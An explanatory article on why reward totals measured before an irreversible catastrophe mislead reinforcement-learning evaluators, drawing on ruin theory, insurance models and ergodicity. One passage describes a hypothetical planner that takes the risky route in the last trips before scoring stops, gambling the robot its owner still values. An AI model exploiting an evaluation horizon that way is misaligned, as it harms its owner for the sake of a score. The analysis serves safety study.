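# Why reward accumulated before a catastrophe misleads learning agents and human evaluators

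## What a reward total counts when a catastrophe is still to come

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens, such as plus one for each empty can a robot picks up or minus one for a lost game of chess. To judge the finished program, designers usually run each version for a while, add up its reward and keep the one with the highest total. Investors who rank funds by past gains do much the same.

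A reward total can mislead when a behavior earns steady reward for a long time and then ends in an irreparable loss. A total taken before the loss includes all the gains but none of the damage. How much it misleads depends on how long the run lasted, what value the designers assigned to the loss, how they averaged over runs, and which runs they kept.

### Policies, returns and hazards

The usual terms come from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. An agent is whatever learns and decides, and its environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Time steps can be any successive stages at which the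 agent makes a decision, such as motor commands or whole journeys, and need not be units of time like seconds or minutes.

Many researchers discount the sum, giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets discounting as a chance that the run ends at the next step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that a discount factor of 0.99 per step yields exactly the same values as no discounting with a 1% chance of dying at every step.

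The evaluation horizon is the length of run over which someone scores a policy. (The "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR reports is a different quantity, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate.)

An absorbing state is one that an agent never leaves once it has entered. Sutton and Barto treat the end of a game or a trip through a maze as entry into an absorbing state where every reward is zero, so that the same formula for total reward covers runs that end and runs that go on forever. A won game and a lost game can end in the same absorbing state and differ only in the rewards collected on the way. If the designers assign no penalty to a bad ending, nothing else in the model records that it was bad.

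A catastrophe is an event after which an agent cannot recover its earlier prospects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Losing reward does not by itself make an event a catastrophe. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a can-collecting robot loses three points whenever its battery runs flat, but people then rescue and recharge it, so its prospects are as good as before.

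Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, isolated this difference experimentally. They had a simulated robot arm push objects on a table without anyone resetting the scene. As they moved the targets closer to the table's edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then fitted a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could now recover from the mistake, and no run ended in permanent failure.

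The last term is hazard, the probability of catastrophe in the next step, given survival so far. To survive a run, an agent has to survive every step of it, so the chance of survival is a product:

(1 − hazard at step 1) × (1 − hazard at step 2) × … × (1 − hazard at the last step)

If the hazard never falls below some fixed positive number, however small, this product of survival chances shrinks towards zero as the run grows longer. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the product the agent's objective instead of the usual sum of payoffs. They also point out that hazard is hard to measure because an observer sees whether a catastrophe happened but never how probable it was.

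### The delivery robot

Researchers in reinforcement learning introduced the example of a delivery robot in 2026. The robot makes repeated trips and can follow either of two policies. The direct route takes 10 time steps and nets 90 points, but each trip has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps, nets 80 points and does the robot no harm. If the robot is destroyed, it earns nothing on that trip or afterwards. Nobody replaces it, and there is no point penalty for the wreck itself.

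On a single trip the direct route looks better. It brings in 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points on average, against 80.

Over many trips the sum runs differently. To collect the reward for trip number k, the robot has to survive k trips in a row, and the probability of that is 0.99^k. The first trip therefore adds 89.1 points to the expected total, the second 88.2, the third 87.3, and so on down. Adding up this geometric series for n trips gives

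90 × (0.99 + 0.99^2 + … + 0.99^n) = 90 × 0.99 × (1 − 0.99^n) / 0.01 = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n)

The term in brackets is the probability that the robot has been wrecked by trip n. As n grows, this probability approaches 1, so the expected total approaches but never exceeds 8,910 points. A robot on the direct route completes 99 trips on average before the fatal one, and 99 × 90 = 8,910. The safe route earns 80 × n, which grows without limit, so it eventually overtakes the direct route. When it overtakes depends on what the evaluator counts.

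| Evaluation ends after | Direct route, expected total | Safe route, total | Wrecks on the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trip | 89 | 80 | 1% |
| 22 trips | 1,767 | 1,760 | 20% |
| 23 trips | 1,839 | 1,840 | 21% |
| 100 trips | 5,649 | 8,000 | 63% |
| 700 steps | 4,501 | 2,800 | 51% |
| 1,000 steps | 5,649 | 4,000 | 63% |
| 1,900 steps | 7,590 | 7,600 | 85% |
| 3,000 steps | 8,473 | 12,000 | 95% |

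The safe route overtakes the direct route at the 23rd trip when totals are compared by trip, but only at about step 1,900 when they are compared by time step. By then, a surviving robot on the direct route would have made 190 trips, and 85% of the robots on that route have been wrecked. The hazard is the same in both halves of the table, but it takes longer to offset the direct route's initial advantage per step because that advantage is larger. The direct route starts out about 11% ahead per trip (89.1 against 80) but more than twice as good per step, because the robot can make two direct trips in the time of one safe trip.

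The direct route's lead also stops growing well before it disappears. From the 12th trip onwards, another direct trip adds less than 80 points to the expected total, so the safe route starts to gain, and it catches up by the 23rd trip. If the routes are compared by time step instead of by trip, the lead starts to shrink at the 81st direct trip, after about 800 steps, and the safe route catches up about 1,100 steps later. An evaluator who stops while the lead is shrinking still reports the direct route as the winner.

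Whether to count trips or steps depends on the robot's work. If its owner has a fixed number of parcels to deliver and does not mind when they arrive, trips are the natural unit. If the robot works as many hours as it can and there is always another parcel, steps are the natural unit. An evaluator who gives 23 trips as the point beyond which a test is long enough cannot then run the test by the clock. The safe robot finishes its 23rd trip at step 460, when the direct route's average is 3,298 points against the safe robot's 1,840, so a test stopped at that step would still favor the direct route.

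Using the median instead of the mean does not remove the problem either. The median robot on the direct route completes 68 trips before its wreck and ends with 6,120 points. The safe route passes this total only on its 77th trip, more than three times as late as with the mean, because catastrophes barely change the median until they have struck about half of the runs.

An evaluator who can watch only one robot is in an even worse position. A robot on the direct route has an 80% chance of completing 22 trips without an accident. If it does, its record shows 1,980 points, compared with 1,760 for a robot on the safe route, and the evaluator can't tell from that record that each trip carried a 1% chance of an accident.

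Repeating a short test many times does not help either. Suppose the evaluator runs 10 trips with each robot, then starts again with a new one. About 9.6% of the robots will be wrecked, and a thousand repetitions will only make that figure more precise. Runs of 100 trips would wreck 63% of them. Shaik and Venkataraman show that if someone resets the agent every T steps, the failure rate per run cannot exceed 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the highest hazard at any step. They therefore also test agents without resets, and report both the share of runs that succeed and the share that end in a state the agent cannot recover from. In one of their navigation tasks, with the trap at a quarter of its range, an unprotected agent succeeded in 25% of runs and ended up permanently stuck in 63%. From the success rate alone, a reader could not tell whether the other runs were slow or permanently stuck.

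### Four faults in the score

Four separate faults can make a policy that ends in catastrophe look good.

1. The horizon is too short. An evaluator who stops the delivery robots after 20 trips finds 1,622 points on the direct route and 1,600 on the safe one, and recommends the direct route for years of service.
2. The catastrophe carries no price. In a toy problem from *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026), an agent that jumps several stairs at once may fall into a pit, and the fall costs it only the one point per step that it would have earned at the goal.
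3. Rare winners dominate the mean. In a coin-betting game that Baumann, in *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning*, describes, a few extremely lucky runs raised the average so much that a learning program came to bet heavily, and nine of its ten test runs finished below their starting wealth.
4. Failed runs drop out of the record. A table of ten-year results that lists only the investment funds still open makes the typical fund look better than it was.

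The delivery robot example shows two problems, a short evaluation horizon and the lack of a penalty for catastrophe. They are easy to confuse because, without a penalty, a catastrophe lowers the total only by the reward the robot would have earned afterward, and an evaluation counts that reward only until the evaluation ends. A wreck with 50 trips to go therefore lowers the total by thousands of points, while a wreck on the final trip lowers it by 90.

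A penalty for wrecks changes the result even in a short test. If the owner deducts L points for a wreck, the expected total for n direct trips becomes (8,910 − L) × (1 − 0.99^n). When L is above 910, a little more than the reward of ten direct trips, the safe route has the higher expected total from the first trip. If the owner counts in time steps instead, the penalty has to be about 4,890 points before the safe route is ahead at every comparison, so a penalty that is large enough when counting trips may be too small when counting time steps.

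A longer test ranks the two fixed routes correctly, but it doesn't stop a planner that chooses a route before each trip from risking the robot near the end. Suppose the planner maximizes the expected total over 1,000 trips, with no penalty for a wreck. The direct route gains 9.1 points per trip and adds a 1% chance of a wreck, so it raises the expected total whenever the remaining trips are worth less than 910 points. The best plan is then to take the safe route 989 times and the direct route for the last 11 trips. Lengthening the test further delays those 11 trips but doesn't reduce their number. This matters if the robot is still valuable to its owner when the scoring stops, as real robots usually are.

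Some measures in learning theory fail to count the loss from a catastrophe, however long the run. Theorists often score an agent by its regret, the gap between its reward and that of a reference policy. Plaut and colleagues describe a version that compares the two only in the states the agent reaches. They illustrate the flaw with a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Once an agent picks the bad action, every further action is equally poor, so the agent counts as a success because no policy could do better from there.

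A robot can earn at most 90 points a trip, so the survivors' totals grow linearly while the number of survivors shrinks by 1% a trip. At 1,900 steps, the 15% of robots still running account for a third of the direct route's average. At 10,000 steps, survivors contribute only about 4 of the 8,910 points. The expected total therefore levels off and ranks the two routes correctly once the horizon is long enough. In the coin game, winnings multiply, so rare winners keep the average misleading even over a longer run.

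The calculation also includes every run, with each wrecked robot keeping the points it earned before the accident. If the owner instead averaged only the robots still on the road at 1,900 steps, the direct route would average 17,100 points and the safe one 7,600. Waiting longer would widen that gap, since a surviving robot on the direct route has earned 90 points on every trip.

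## Ruin and the chance of ever reaching it

A delivery robot that keeps to the direct route will certainly crash eventually, because every trip carries the same 1% hazard. But some gamblers and insurers never run out of money, because their winnings or profits build up a reserve, and a larger reserve makes the next loss less dangerous. How many avoid ruin depends on how fast the reserve grows and how large a single loss can be.

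Ruin means running out of the resource needed to continue. *M8 Ruin Models* (Chen, 2026), a set of lecture notes for actuaries, defines an insurer's ruin as the moment its surplus first drops below zero. The surplus is the starting capital plus premiums received, minus claims paid.

This definition does not depend on the size of the loss. Suppose an insurer's surplus has grown from 100 to 500, and then a storm costs it 300. That is a drawdown of 60%, but the insurer still has 200 and continues to operate. Another insurer, with a surplus of 10, is ruined by a claim for 10.5.

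Actuaries distinguish the probability of finite-time ruin, which is ruin by a given date, from the probability of ultimate ruin, which is ruin at any time. The finite-time probability rises toward the ultimate one as the date moves further off. Regulators usually set finite-time rules, such as Chen's example of a requirement to stay solvent over a period with 99% probability. If the period is one year, an insurer that only just meets the rule every year has a 39.5% chance of ruin within 50 years.

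### When repeated risk makes ruin certain

With a constant hazard p, the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − p)^n. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) gives the example of a one-in-ten-thousand hazard. At that rate, ruin becomes more likely than not after 6,932 exposures, and its probability reaches 99% after about 46,000. The paper concludes that people must treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. That goes too far for someone who will take the risk only a hundred times, because their chance of ruin is about 1%. The conclusion also fails when the hazard falls fast enough that ruin never becomes certain.

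If the hazard h_k at every step k is below 1, an agent has a positive chance of surviving forever when the sum h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + … is finite, and no chance when it is infinite.

Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), the chance of surviving n steps is at most e^(−(h_1 + … + h_n)), which goes to zero if the sum of the hazards grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some step add up to less than 1/2. An agent has some chance of reaching that step, and if it does, it has a better than even chance of never failing.

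So an agent has a real chance of surviving forever only if the hazard falls toward zero fast enough. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which comes to 1/(n + 1). In ordinary probability theory, the chance of surviving forever is then zero, while *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives it an infinitely small value. Hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fall faster, and the chance of surviving them forever is 1/2.

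This applies to the debate about nuclear war. *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (Nye, 2022) quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk of war is 1% this year and people cut it by 20% each year, the risk for all time is only 5%. The yearly risks add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.05, and the exact probability is slightly lower, at 4.9%. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) found that any constant rate of reduction keeps the eventual probability below 1, but that war becomes certain if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, if the cut is 20% in the first year, 16% in the second, 12.8% in the third, and so on, the yearly risk falls from 1% but levels off at about 0.35%. War is then certain eventually, because the yearly risk never drops below that level.

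*Survival Strategies* (2008) applies the same idea to data copied across hard drives, which are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. The owner starts with one drive and adds another each year, and each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year. The chance of losing the data is then 1/2 in the first year and halves every year after that. The data have a 29% chance of lasting forever, the same as the chance of surviving 1.79 years at a constant 50% annual risk. But this works only if the drives fail independently. If a fire has even a 0.1% chance each year of destroying every copy, the annual risk never falls below 0.1%, and the data are certain to be lost eventually. *Survival Strategies* therefore requires its program to eliminate every constant risk of universal destruction. That is hard to do in practice, which is the best argument for taking the slogan about repeated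 risk seriously.

The hazard can also fall without anyone making the work safer. Suppose half of the delivery robots have a faulty part that gives them a 2% chance of crashing on each trip, and the other half never crash. The hazard across the fleet on the first trip is 1%, as before. As the faulty robots crash, the hazard among those still running drops toward zero, and half of the fleet runs forever. Someone who assumed the hazard stayed at 1% would calculate the chance of surviving n trips as 0.99^n and wrongly predict that every robot eventually crashes.

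### The gambler's ruin

The oldest version of the problem dates to letters between French mathematicians in the 1650s. A gambler bets one unit at a time against an opponent with unlimited money, winning each bet with probability p and losing it with probability q = 1 − p.

Let r be the probability that a gambler with one unit eventually goes broke. Either the first bet loses, or it wins and the gambler, now holding two units, later loses both. To lose two units the gambler has to fall by one unit twice, and each fall has probability r. Hence

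r = q + p × r²

The equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = q/p. If the gambler wins half of the bets or fewer, q/p is at least 1, so ruin is certain. If the gambler wins more than half, the money grows on average, there is some chance that it never comes back down, and the right solution is q/p. A gambler who starts with k units has to fall by one unit k times, so

probability of ruin from k units = (q/p)^k

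With a 51% chance of winning each bet, q/p is 49/51, or about 0.961. In this favorable game, a gambler who starts with 10 units has a 67% chance of eventually going broke, and one who starts with 100 units has a 1.8% chance.

| Starting money | Ruin within 100 bets | Within 1,000 bets | Within 10,000 bets | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 26% | 59% | 67% | 67% |
| 100 units | practically 0 | 0.02% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

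Of the gamblers who eventually go broke, most who start with 10 units do so within a test of 1,000 bets, but only about one in a hundred who start with 100 do. The larger reserve makes the gambler much safer, but a test has to run much longer to find the remaining risk.

Ruin is not certain here, even though anyone who plays forever will have long losing streaks. Gamblers who have survived a long time are mostly rich enough to withstand the streaks, so their hazard falls fast enough for its sum over all bets to be finite. In a fair game the hazard also falls, but only to about 1/(2n) at the nth bet, so its sum grows without limit. A gambler who starts a fair game with 10 units has an 8% chance of surviving 10,000 bets and no chance of surviving forever.

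The formula also assumes a constant stake of one unit. A gambler who raises the stake after wins and never lowers it after losses can face certain ruin even at favorable odds. If N losses in a row would always ruin the gambler, every block of N bets carries a hazard of at least q^N, which is again a constant.

The records of the gamblers who go broke look exactly like those of people who win only 49% of their bets. Every sequence of bets that leads from 10 units to zero contains ten more losses than wins, so swapping p and q would raise the probability of every such sequence by the same factor, (p/q)^10, without changing their relative probabilities.

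### An insurer's surplus

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced the standard model of an insurer's ruin in 1903, and Harald Cramér republished the work in the 1930s. In the Cramér–Lundberg model an insurer starts with a surplus u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random moments, on average λ of them a year, and their sizes are independent of each other, with mean m. So

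surplus at time t = u + c × t − (all claims up to time t)

The insurer expects to pay λ × m a year and charges c = (1 + θ) × λ × m, where the extra share θ is the safety loading. The loading has to be positive because, if premiums only match expected claims, the insurer is in the position of the gambler in a fair game and, as *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) notes, eventual ruin is certain. Chen lists what the model leaves out, including expenses, interest on the surplus and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves).

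Lundberg's main result is an upper bound on the probability of ultimate ruin:

probability of ultimate ruin ≤ e^(−R × u)

The number R, which actuaries call the adjustment coefficient, measures how much protection each unit of surplus buys. It is the positive solution of

average of e^(R × claim) = 1 + (1 + θ) × m × R

The bound comes from tracking e^(−R × surplus), where R is the one positive value that keeps the average of this quantity constant even though the surplus tends to grow. The quantity starts at e^(−R × u). At the moment of ruin the surplus is negative, so the quantity is greater than 1. If the probability of ruin were higher than e^(−R × u), the ruined insurers alone would push the average above its starting value, which is impossible because the average is constant. The gambler's formula is the same result with R = ln(p/q). A gambler who bets single units lands exactly on zero,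 so the bound becomes an equality.

For one type of claim the exact answer is equally short. Suppose claims are exponential, meaning that the chance of a claim larger than x is e^(−x/m). Then, as Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, shows,

probability of ultimate ruin = 1/(1 + θ) × e^(−θ × u / ((1 + θ) × m))

With exponential claims of mean 1, a loading of 0.2 and a starting surplus of 10, R is 0.2/1.2 = 1/6, and Lundberg's bound on the probability of ruin is e^(−10/6), or 18.9%. The exact probability is the bound divided by the average of e^(R × shortfall), where the shortfall is measured at ruin. The shortfall is also exponential with mean 1, so this average is 1.2 and the exact probability is 15.7%. The bound is higher because it replaces the average with its minimum possible value, 1.

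An insurer that charges 20% more than its expected claims and holds ten average claims in reserve has about a 16% chance of eventual ruin. With 20 claims in reserve the chance drops to 3%, and with no reserve it is 83%. If the insurer holds ten claims in reserve but charges only 10% more than its expected claims, the chance is 37%.

The formula does not include the number of claims per year. An insurer that doubles its business on the same terms doubles both its premiums and its claims, so the same process runs twice as fast. Ruin is no more likely, but if it happens, it comes sooner. The number of claims is therefore a better measure of a test's length for an evaluator than the number of years.

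The chance of detecting ruin also depends on how often someone checks the surplus. Fang, in *MTH5126 Statistics for Insurance*, considers an insurer with a loading of 0.2, a starting surplus of 15 average claims, and 150 expected claims a year. Its chance of ruin within the first year is almost the same as its chance of ever being ruined, which is 6.8% by the exact formula. The chance that its surplus is negative on the last day of the year is only about 0.5%. Most insurers whose surplus falls below zero during the year are back above zero by the end of it if they are allowed to keep trading, so a yearly check would miss most of these ruins.

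With claims of this kind, a long test also provides a good deal of information about the more distant future. *On distributional and asymptotic results for exponential functional of renewal -- reward processes* (2020) proves that the gap between the probabilities of finite-time and ultimate ruin shrinks exponentially fast as the horizon grows. Motivated by fixed-term mortgages, the paper proposes using the ultimate probability, which is often easier to calculate, to approximate the finite-time one. The proof requires that very large losses be exponentially rare.

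### When one claim is enough

Claims from fires, storms and floods often break that requirement because they have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of a very large claim falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The average of e^(R × claim) is then infinite for every positive R, so there is no adjustment coefficient and no Lundberg bound. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) therefore sets the classical theory aside for these claims. *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes* (Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller, 2004) describes models with such claims as quite realistic, given the large claims that insurers had recently faced.

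For example, claims could follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of a claim larger than x is 1/(1 + x)². The mean claim is 1, as in the exponential example, and the median is lower, at 0.41 compared with 0.69. But one claim in 121 is larger than 10, compared with one in 22,000 for exponential claims.

Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, survey a large class of heavy-tailed claims that includes this one. In this class, when several claims add up to a very large total, the largest of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. For a large starting surplus u, their result gives

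probability of ultimate ruin ≈ (1/θ) × (average part of a claim above u) / m

In the Pareto case with a loading of 0.2, this is 5/(1 + u), so a surplus of 1,000 average claims leaves a 0.5% chance of ruin. With exponential claims, a surplus of 100 leaves a chance of about one in 20 million. Doubling a large surplus roughly squares the chance of ruin in the exponential case but only halves it in the Pareto case. *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025) finds the same power-law decline in portfolios where a single extreme claim causes insolvency.

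The 0.5% matches the sum of the risks of ruin from each future claim. With a surplus of 1,000, the chance that the next claim is large enough to ruin the insurer is about one in a million. The surplus grows by 0.2 per claim on average, so this risk slowly falls, and the risks from all future claims add up to 1/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.005.

This calculation holds only if the profits stay in the business. If the owners pay out everything above 1,000 as dividends, the hazard never falls below about one in a million per claim, and ruin becomes certain. The company's yearly accounts would show steady profits and dividends, but not that the payouts had raised the chance of ruin from 0.5% to 100%.

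The two kinds of claims also lead to ruin in different ways. With exponential claims, a large reserve usually runs down over a long bad spell, much like that of the gambler who seems to have been playing at 49%. At a loading of 0.2, the insurers that fail look as if they had been receiving 20% more claims than expected, each 20% larger than expected. Their surplus falls by about 0.24 for every claim they had expected, so a reserve of 100 takes roughly 400 expected claims to disappear, and someone reading the accounts would see the decline before the ruin.

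When claims are heavy-tailed, ruin usually comes from one very large claim rather than a bad spell. Actuaries had long believed this, and Asmussen and Klüppelberg (1996) confirmed it in *Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk*. Until that large claim arrives, as Goldie and Klüppelberg put it, the process behaves in a typical way. For a profitable insurer this means a growing surplus, so the accounts of an insurer about to fail look much like other insurers' accounts.

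Ruin can also take a very long time to happen. Goldie and Klüppelberg's result on finite-time ruin implies that, in the Pareto example, half of all eventual ruins are still to come when ordinary profits have doubled the starting surplus, and a tenth are still to come when profits have multiplied it by ten. An insurer that starts with 1,000 and earns 0.2 per claim needs 5,000 claims to double its surplus and 45,000 to multiply it by ten.

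Reinsurance changes this by capping what the insurer pays for any one claim. When no claim exceeds M, Chen gives ln(1 + θ)/M as a lower bound for the adjustment coefficient R. If reinsurance caps each claim at 10 and the insurer keeps a loading θ of 0.2 on the claims it still pays, R is at least 0.018. With a surplus of 1,000, the chance of ultimate ruin is then less than one in 80 million.

All of these figures assume that the insurer knows its true loading, which is hard to estimate when large claims are rare. Suppose ordinary claims cost 1, one claim in 10,000 costs 5,000, and the insurer charges 1.2 per claim. The average claim costs 1.5, so the insurer loses 0.3 per claim on average and is certain to be ruined eventually. But after 1,000 claims, about nine in ten such insurers have not yet had a large one. Each of them has collected 1,200 in premiums and paid out 1,000, so its accounts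 show the 20% loading it meant to charge.

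## The average over many runs and the average over one long run

An evaluator who wants a thousand yearly results can follow a thousand insurers for one year or one insurer for a thousand years. The choice affects the average, because a company that fails in year 40 has no profit in year 41, while a thousand companies in their first year all start with their reserves intact.

### Two ways of averaging

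Let x_i(t) be some quantity, such as reward or wealth, in run i at step t. The ensemble average is the mean of x_i(t) over many runs at a fixed step t. The time average is the mean of x_i(t) over all the steps of a single run, as the number of steps grows large.

ensemble average at step t = (x_1(t) + x_2(t) + … + x_N(t)) / N, as N grows without limit

time average of run i = (x_i(1) + x_i(2) + … + x_i(T)) / T, as T grows without limit

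The ensemble average, taken over many runs, is the expected value. A process is ergodic if this average equals the average over one long run. In Murray's (2017) example, ten thousand dice rolled once each average about 3.5, and so does one die rolled ten thousand times.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, give the condition under which the two averages are equal. The expected value must stay constant over time, and the time average of a run must converge to it with probability one. Whether this holds depends on the quantity as well as the process. For a delivery robot on the safe route, the running total of reward doesn't meet the condition because it keeps rising, but the reward per trip does, and both of its averages are 80 points.

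### The coin game

Peters and Gell-Mann's main example is a coin-toss game in which a player stakes their whole wealth in every round. The coin is fair, and the player's wealth grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails.

On average a round multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who keeps going gets heads about half the time, and a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

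The two results already differ after two rounds. The four equally likely outcomes are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting wealth. Their mean is 1.1025, but only one player in four is ahead. After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05^100, or about 131 times the starting wealth. The median player gets 50 heads and ends with 0.9^50, or about half a percent, of the starting wealth. A player needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, which has a 13.6% chance of happening. Murray's simulation of 40,000 players who started with $100 gave similar results, with a median of $0.52 and losses for 85% of players.

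The mean is so high because of a few extremely lucky players. Turning one tail into a head multiplies a player's final wealth by 2.5, but beyond an even split, runs with more heads are rarer. For 100 rounds, the two effects balance at 72 heads, which leaves a player with 2.9 million times the starting wealth. Only about one player in 160,000 gets 72 heads or more, but these players account for half of the mean. Farmer explains in *The Peters Paradox* that the largest possible gain grows fast enough to outweigh all the likelier losses.

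Even a sample as large as Murray's has only a 22% chance of including one of those players, so a simulation of this size usually misses half of the expected value. That shortfall is hard to see on Murray's logarithmic chart.

Adding more runs helps only for a while. The expected value comes mostly from runs in which about five tosses in seven are heads, and the chance of such a run falls roughly tenfold with every 24 rounds. An evaluator therefore needs about ten times as many runs to keep the sample mean close to the expected value for another 24 rounds. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, found the same pattern in a continuous version of the game, where the expected value grew by 5% per unit of time. They averaged groups of up to 1,024 runs, and each doubling of the group size delayed a clear departure from the expected value by only about 2.7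 units.

Peters and Klein also proved that the average of any finite group eventually shrinks at the same rate as a single run. If 1,000 players each play 1,000 rounds of the coin game, there is an 87% chance that none of them ends up ahead. The group's average wealth is then below its starting level, while the expected value is about 1.5 × 10^21 times that level. An evaluator who averages enough runs of a given length will therefore find growth of 5% a round, but if the number of runs stays fixed and the runs get long enough, the average shrinks by 5% a round.

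Following one run for a long time does not help an evaluator who averages the wrong quantity. A reader of Murray's post correctly objected that the percentage return per round is ergodic. Half of a player's returns are +50% and half are −40%, so they average +5% along a single run as well as across players. A report of the average return per round would therefore show a 5% gain while the player's money disappeared.

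### The same gamble with a fixed stake

The coin game misleads because its gains and losses compound. Peters and Gell-Mann also repeated the gamble with a fixed stake, so a player who starts with $1 gains 50 cents on every head and loses 40 cents on every tail, however much money they have.

The expected gain is 5 cents a round, the same as in the first round of the compounding game. But now each round's result is added to the total instead of multiplying it, so a lucky toss does not make the next gain larger, and the mean and median stay close.

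| Rounds | Mean, whole wealth staked | Median | Players ahead | Mean and median, fixed stake | Players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.10 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% | 1.50 | 62% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% | 6 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^−23 | 0.01% | 51 | 99.98% |

With the same coin and the same odds, a player who gets 50 heads in 100 rounds ends up $5 ahead if they bet a fixed amount each round, but loses 99.5% of their money if they bet all of it each round.

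Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, recalls an example from John Kelly, for whom the Kelly criterion for sizing bets is named. A gambler is given one dollar a week to bet on horses and cannot reinvest the winnings. The gambler does best by maximizing the expected return, because wealth is the sum of separate weekly results.

The fixed-stake columns assume that players can go into debt. If players have to stop when their money runs out, more than half of those who start with $1 eventually go broke, because a few early tails are enough. With $10 and the same $1 stake, fewer than 1% do. A fixed stake removes the distortion from compounding, but players can still go broke.

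### When a longer evaluation corrects the mean

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that the delivery robot is a variation on Russian roulette. Suppose a player spins a revolver with one bullet in six chambers before each round and wins one point for every round survived. Another player earns half a point per round without the gun. After seven rounds, the roulette player's average total is still higher, at 3.6 points to 3.5, but from the eighth round on it is lower. As with the robot, an evaluator who uses the expected total makes a mistake only if the horizon is too short.

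In the coin game there is no such horizon. If a player stakes a share a of their wealth in each round, Baumann and colleagues give the expected wealth after T rounds as

expected wealth = starting wealth × (1 + 0.05 × a)^T

The expected value is largest at a = 1 for any T. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round grows it by about 0.6% a round in the long run, but has a lower expected value than a player who stakes everything. Staking everything ruins nearly everyone who does it, yet its advantage in expected value grows with the length of the evaluation.

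Planning further ahead makes no difference either. *Meetup Notes*, a forum discussion of Peters's work, explains that the best policy for expected money multiplies expected wealth by the same factor in every later round, no matter how much the player has by then. Every option in the current round therefore gains by the same proportion, and their order stays the same. The delivery robot's planner, by contrast, changed routes near the end.

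On the direct route, the median took more than three times as many trips as the mean to reveal the problem. But in the coin game, the median shows a loss after two rounds, while the mean never shows one.

The coin game contains no catastrophe in the strict sense, because a player can recover from any single loss and wealth never reaches zero. Even so, a typical player who starts with $100 has less than a cent after about 175 rounds.

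When gains compound until an absorbing catastrophe, a longer horizon may not help. Suppose Russian roulette players double their fortune in each round they survive and lose it all when they die. After 20 rounds, 2.6% of them are alive, and the average fortune, counting the dead as zero, is about 27,000 times the starting amount. Playing raises the average at every horizon because the survivors' fortunes grow faster than their number shrinks. If their fortunes grew by only 10% a round, the average would fall from the start.

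Young (2009), in *Large deviations*, uses an even simpler case, in which each step multiplies a quantity by zero or two with equal probability. The mean stays at 1. After 20 steps, all of it comes from the one sequence in about a million that contains no zero.

*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how multiplying rewards differs mathematically from adding them. When rewards are added, a state that an agent eventually leaves for good contributes its reward times the expected number of visits, which is a finite amount, like the 8,910 points that the robot's direct route can bring in. When rewards are multiplied, such a state can make the expected value infinite. In one of the paper's examples, a quantity triples at each step, and after each step the run has a 1 in 2 chance of moving to a state where the quantity stops changing. Half of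 the runs end at 3, a quarter at 9, an eighth at 27, and so on. Every run ends at a finite value, but the average is infinite because it is the sum of 3/2, 9/4, 27/8 and so on, which grows without limit.

Baier and colleagues also describe a plant population that grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, where good and bad years are equally likely. The average yearly factor is 1.025, so the expected population after 100 years is about 12 times the original. The median population is 28% of the original, and in the long run almost every population shrinks toward zero. Baier and colleagues follow each run to infinity before taking the expected value, which gives zero. An evaluator who takes the expected value after any finite number of years finds growth.

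### Which processes make the averages agree

With a fixed policy, the usual model in reinforcement learning becomes a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Baumann and colleagues prove two results about when the rewards from such a chain are ergodic. Both assume a finite number of states, constant transition probabilities, and a reward that depends only on the latest step.

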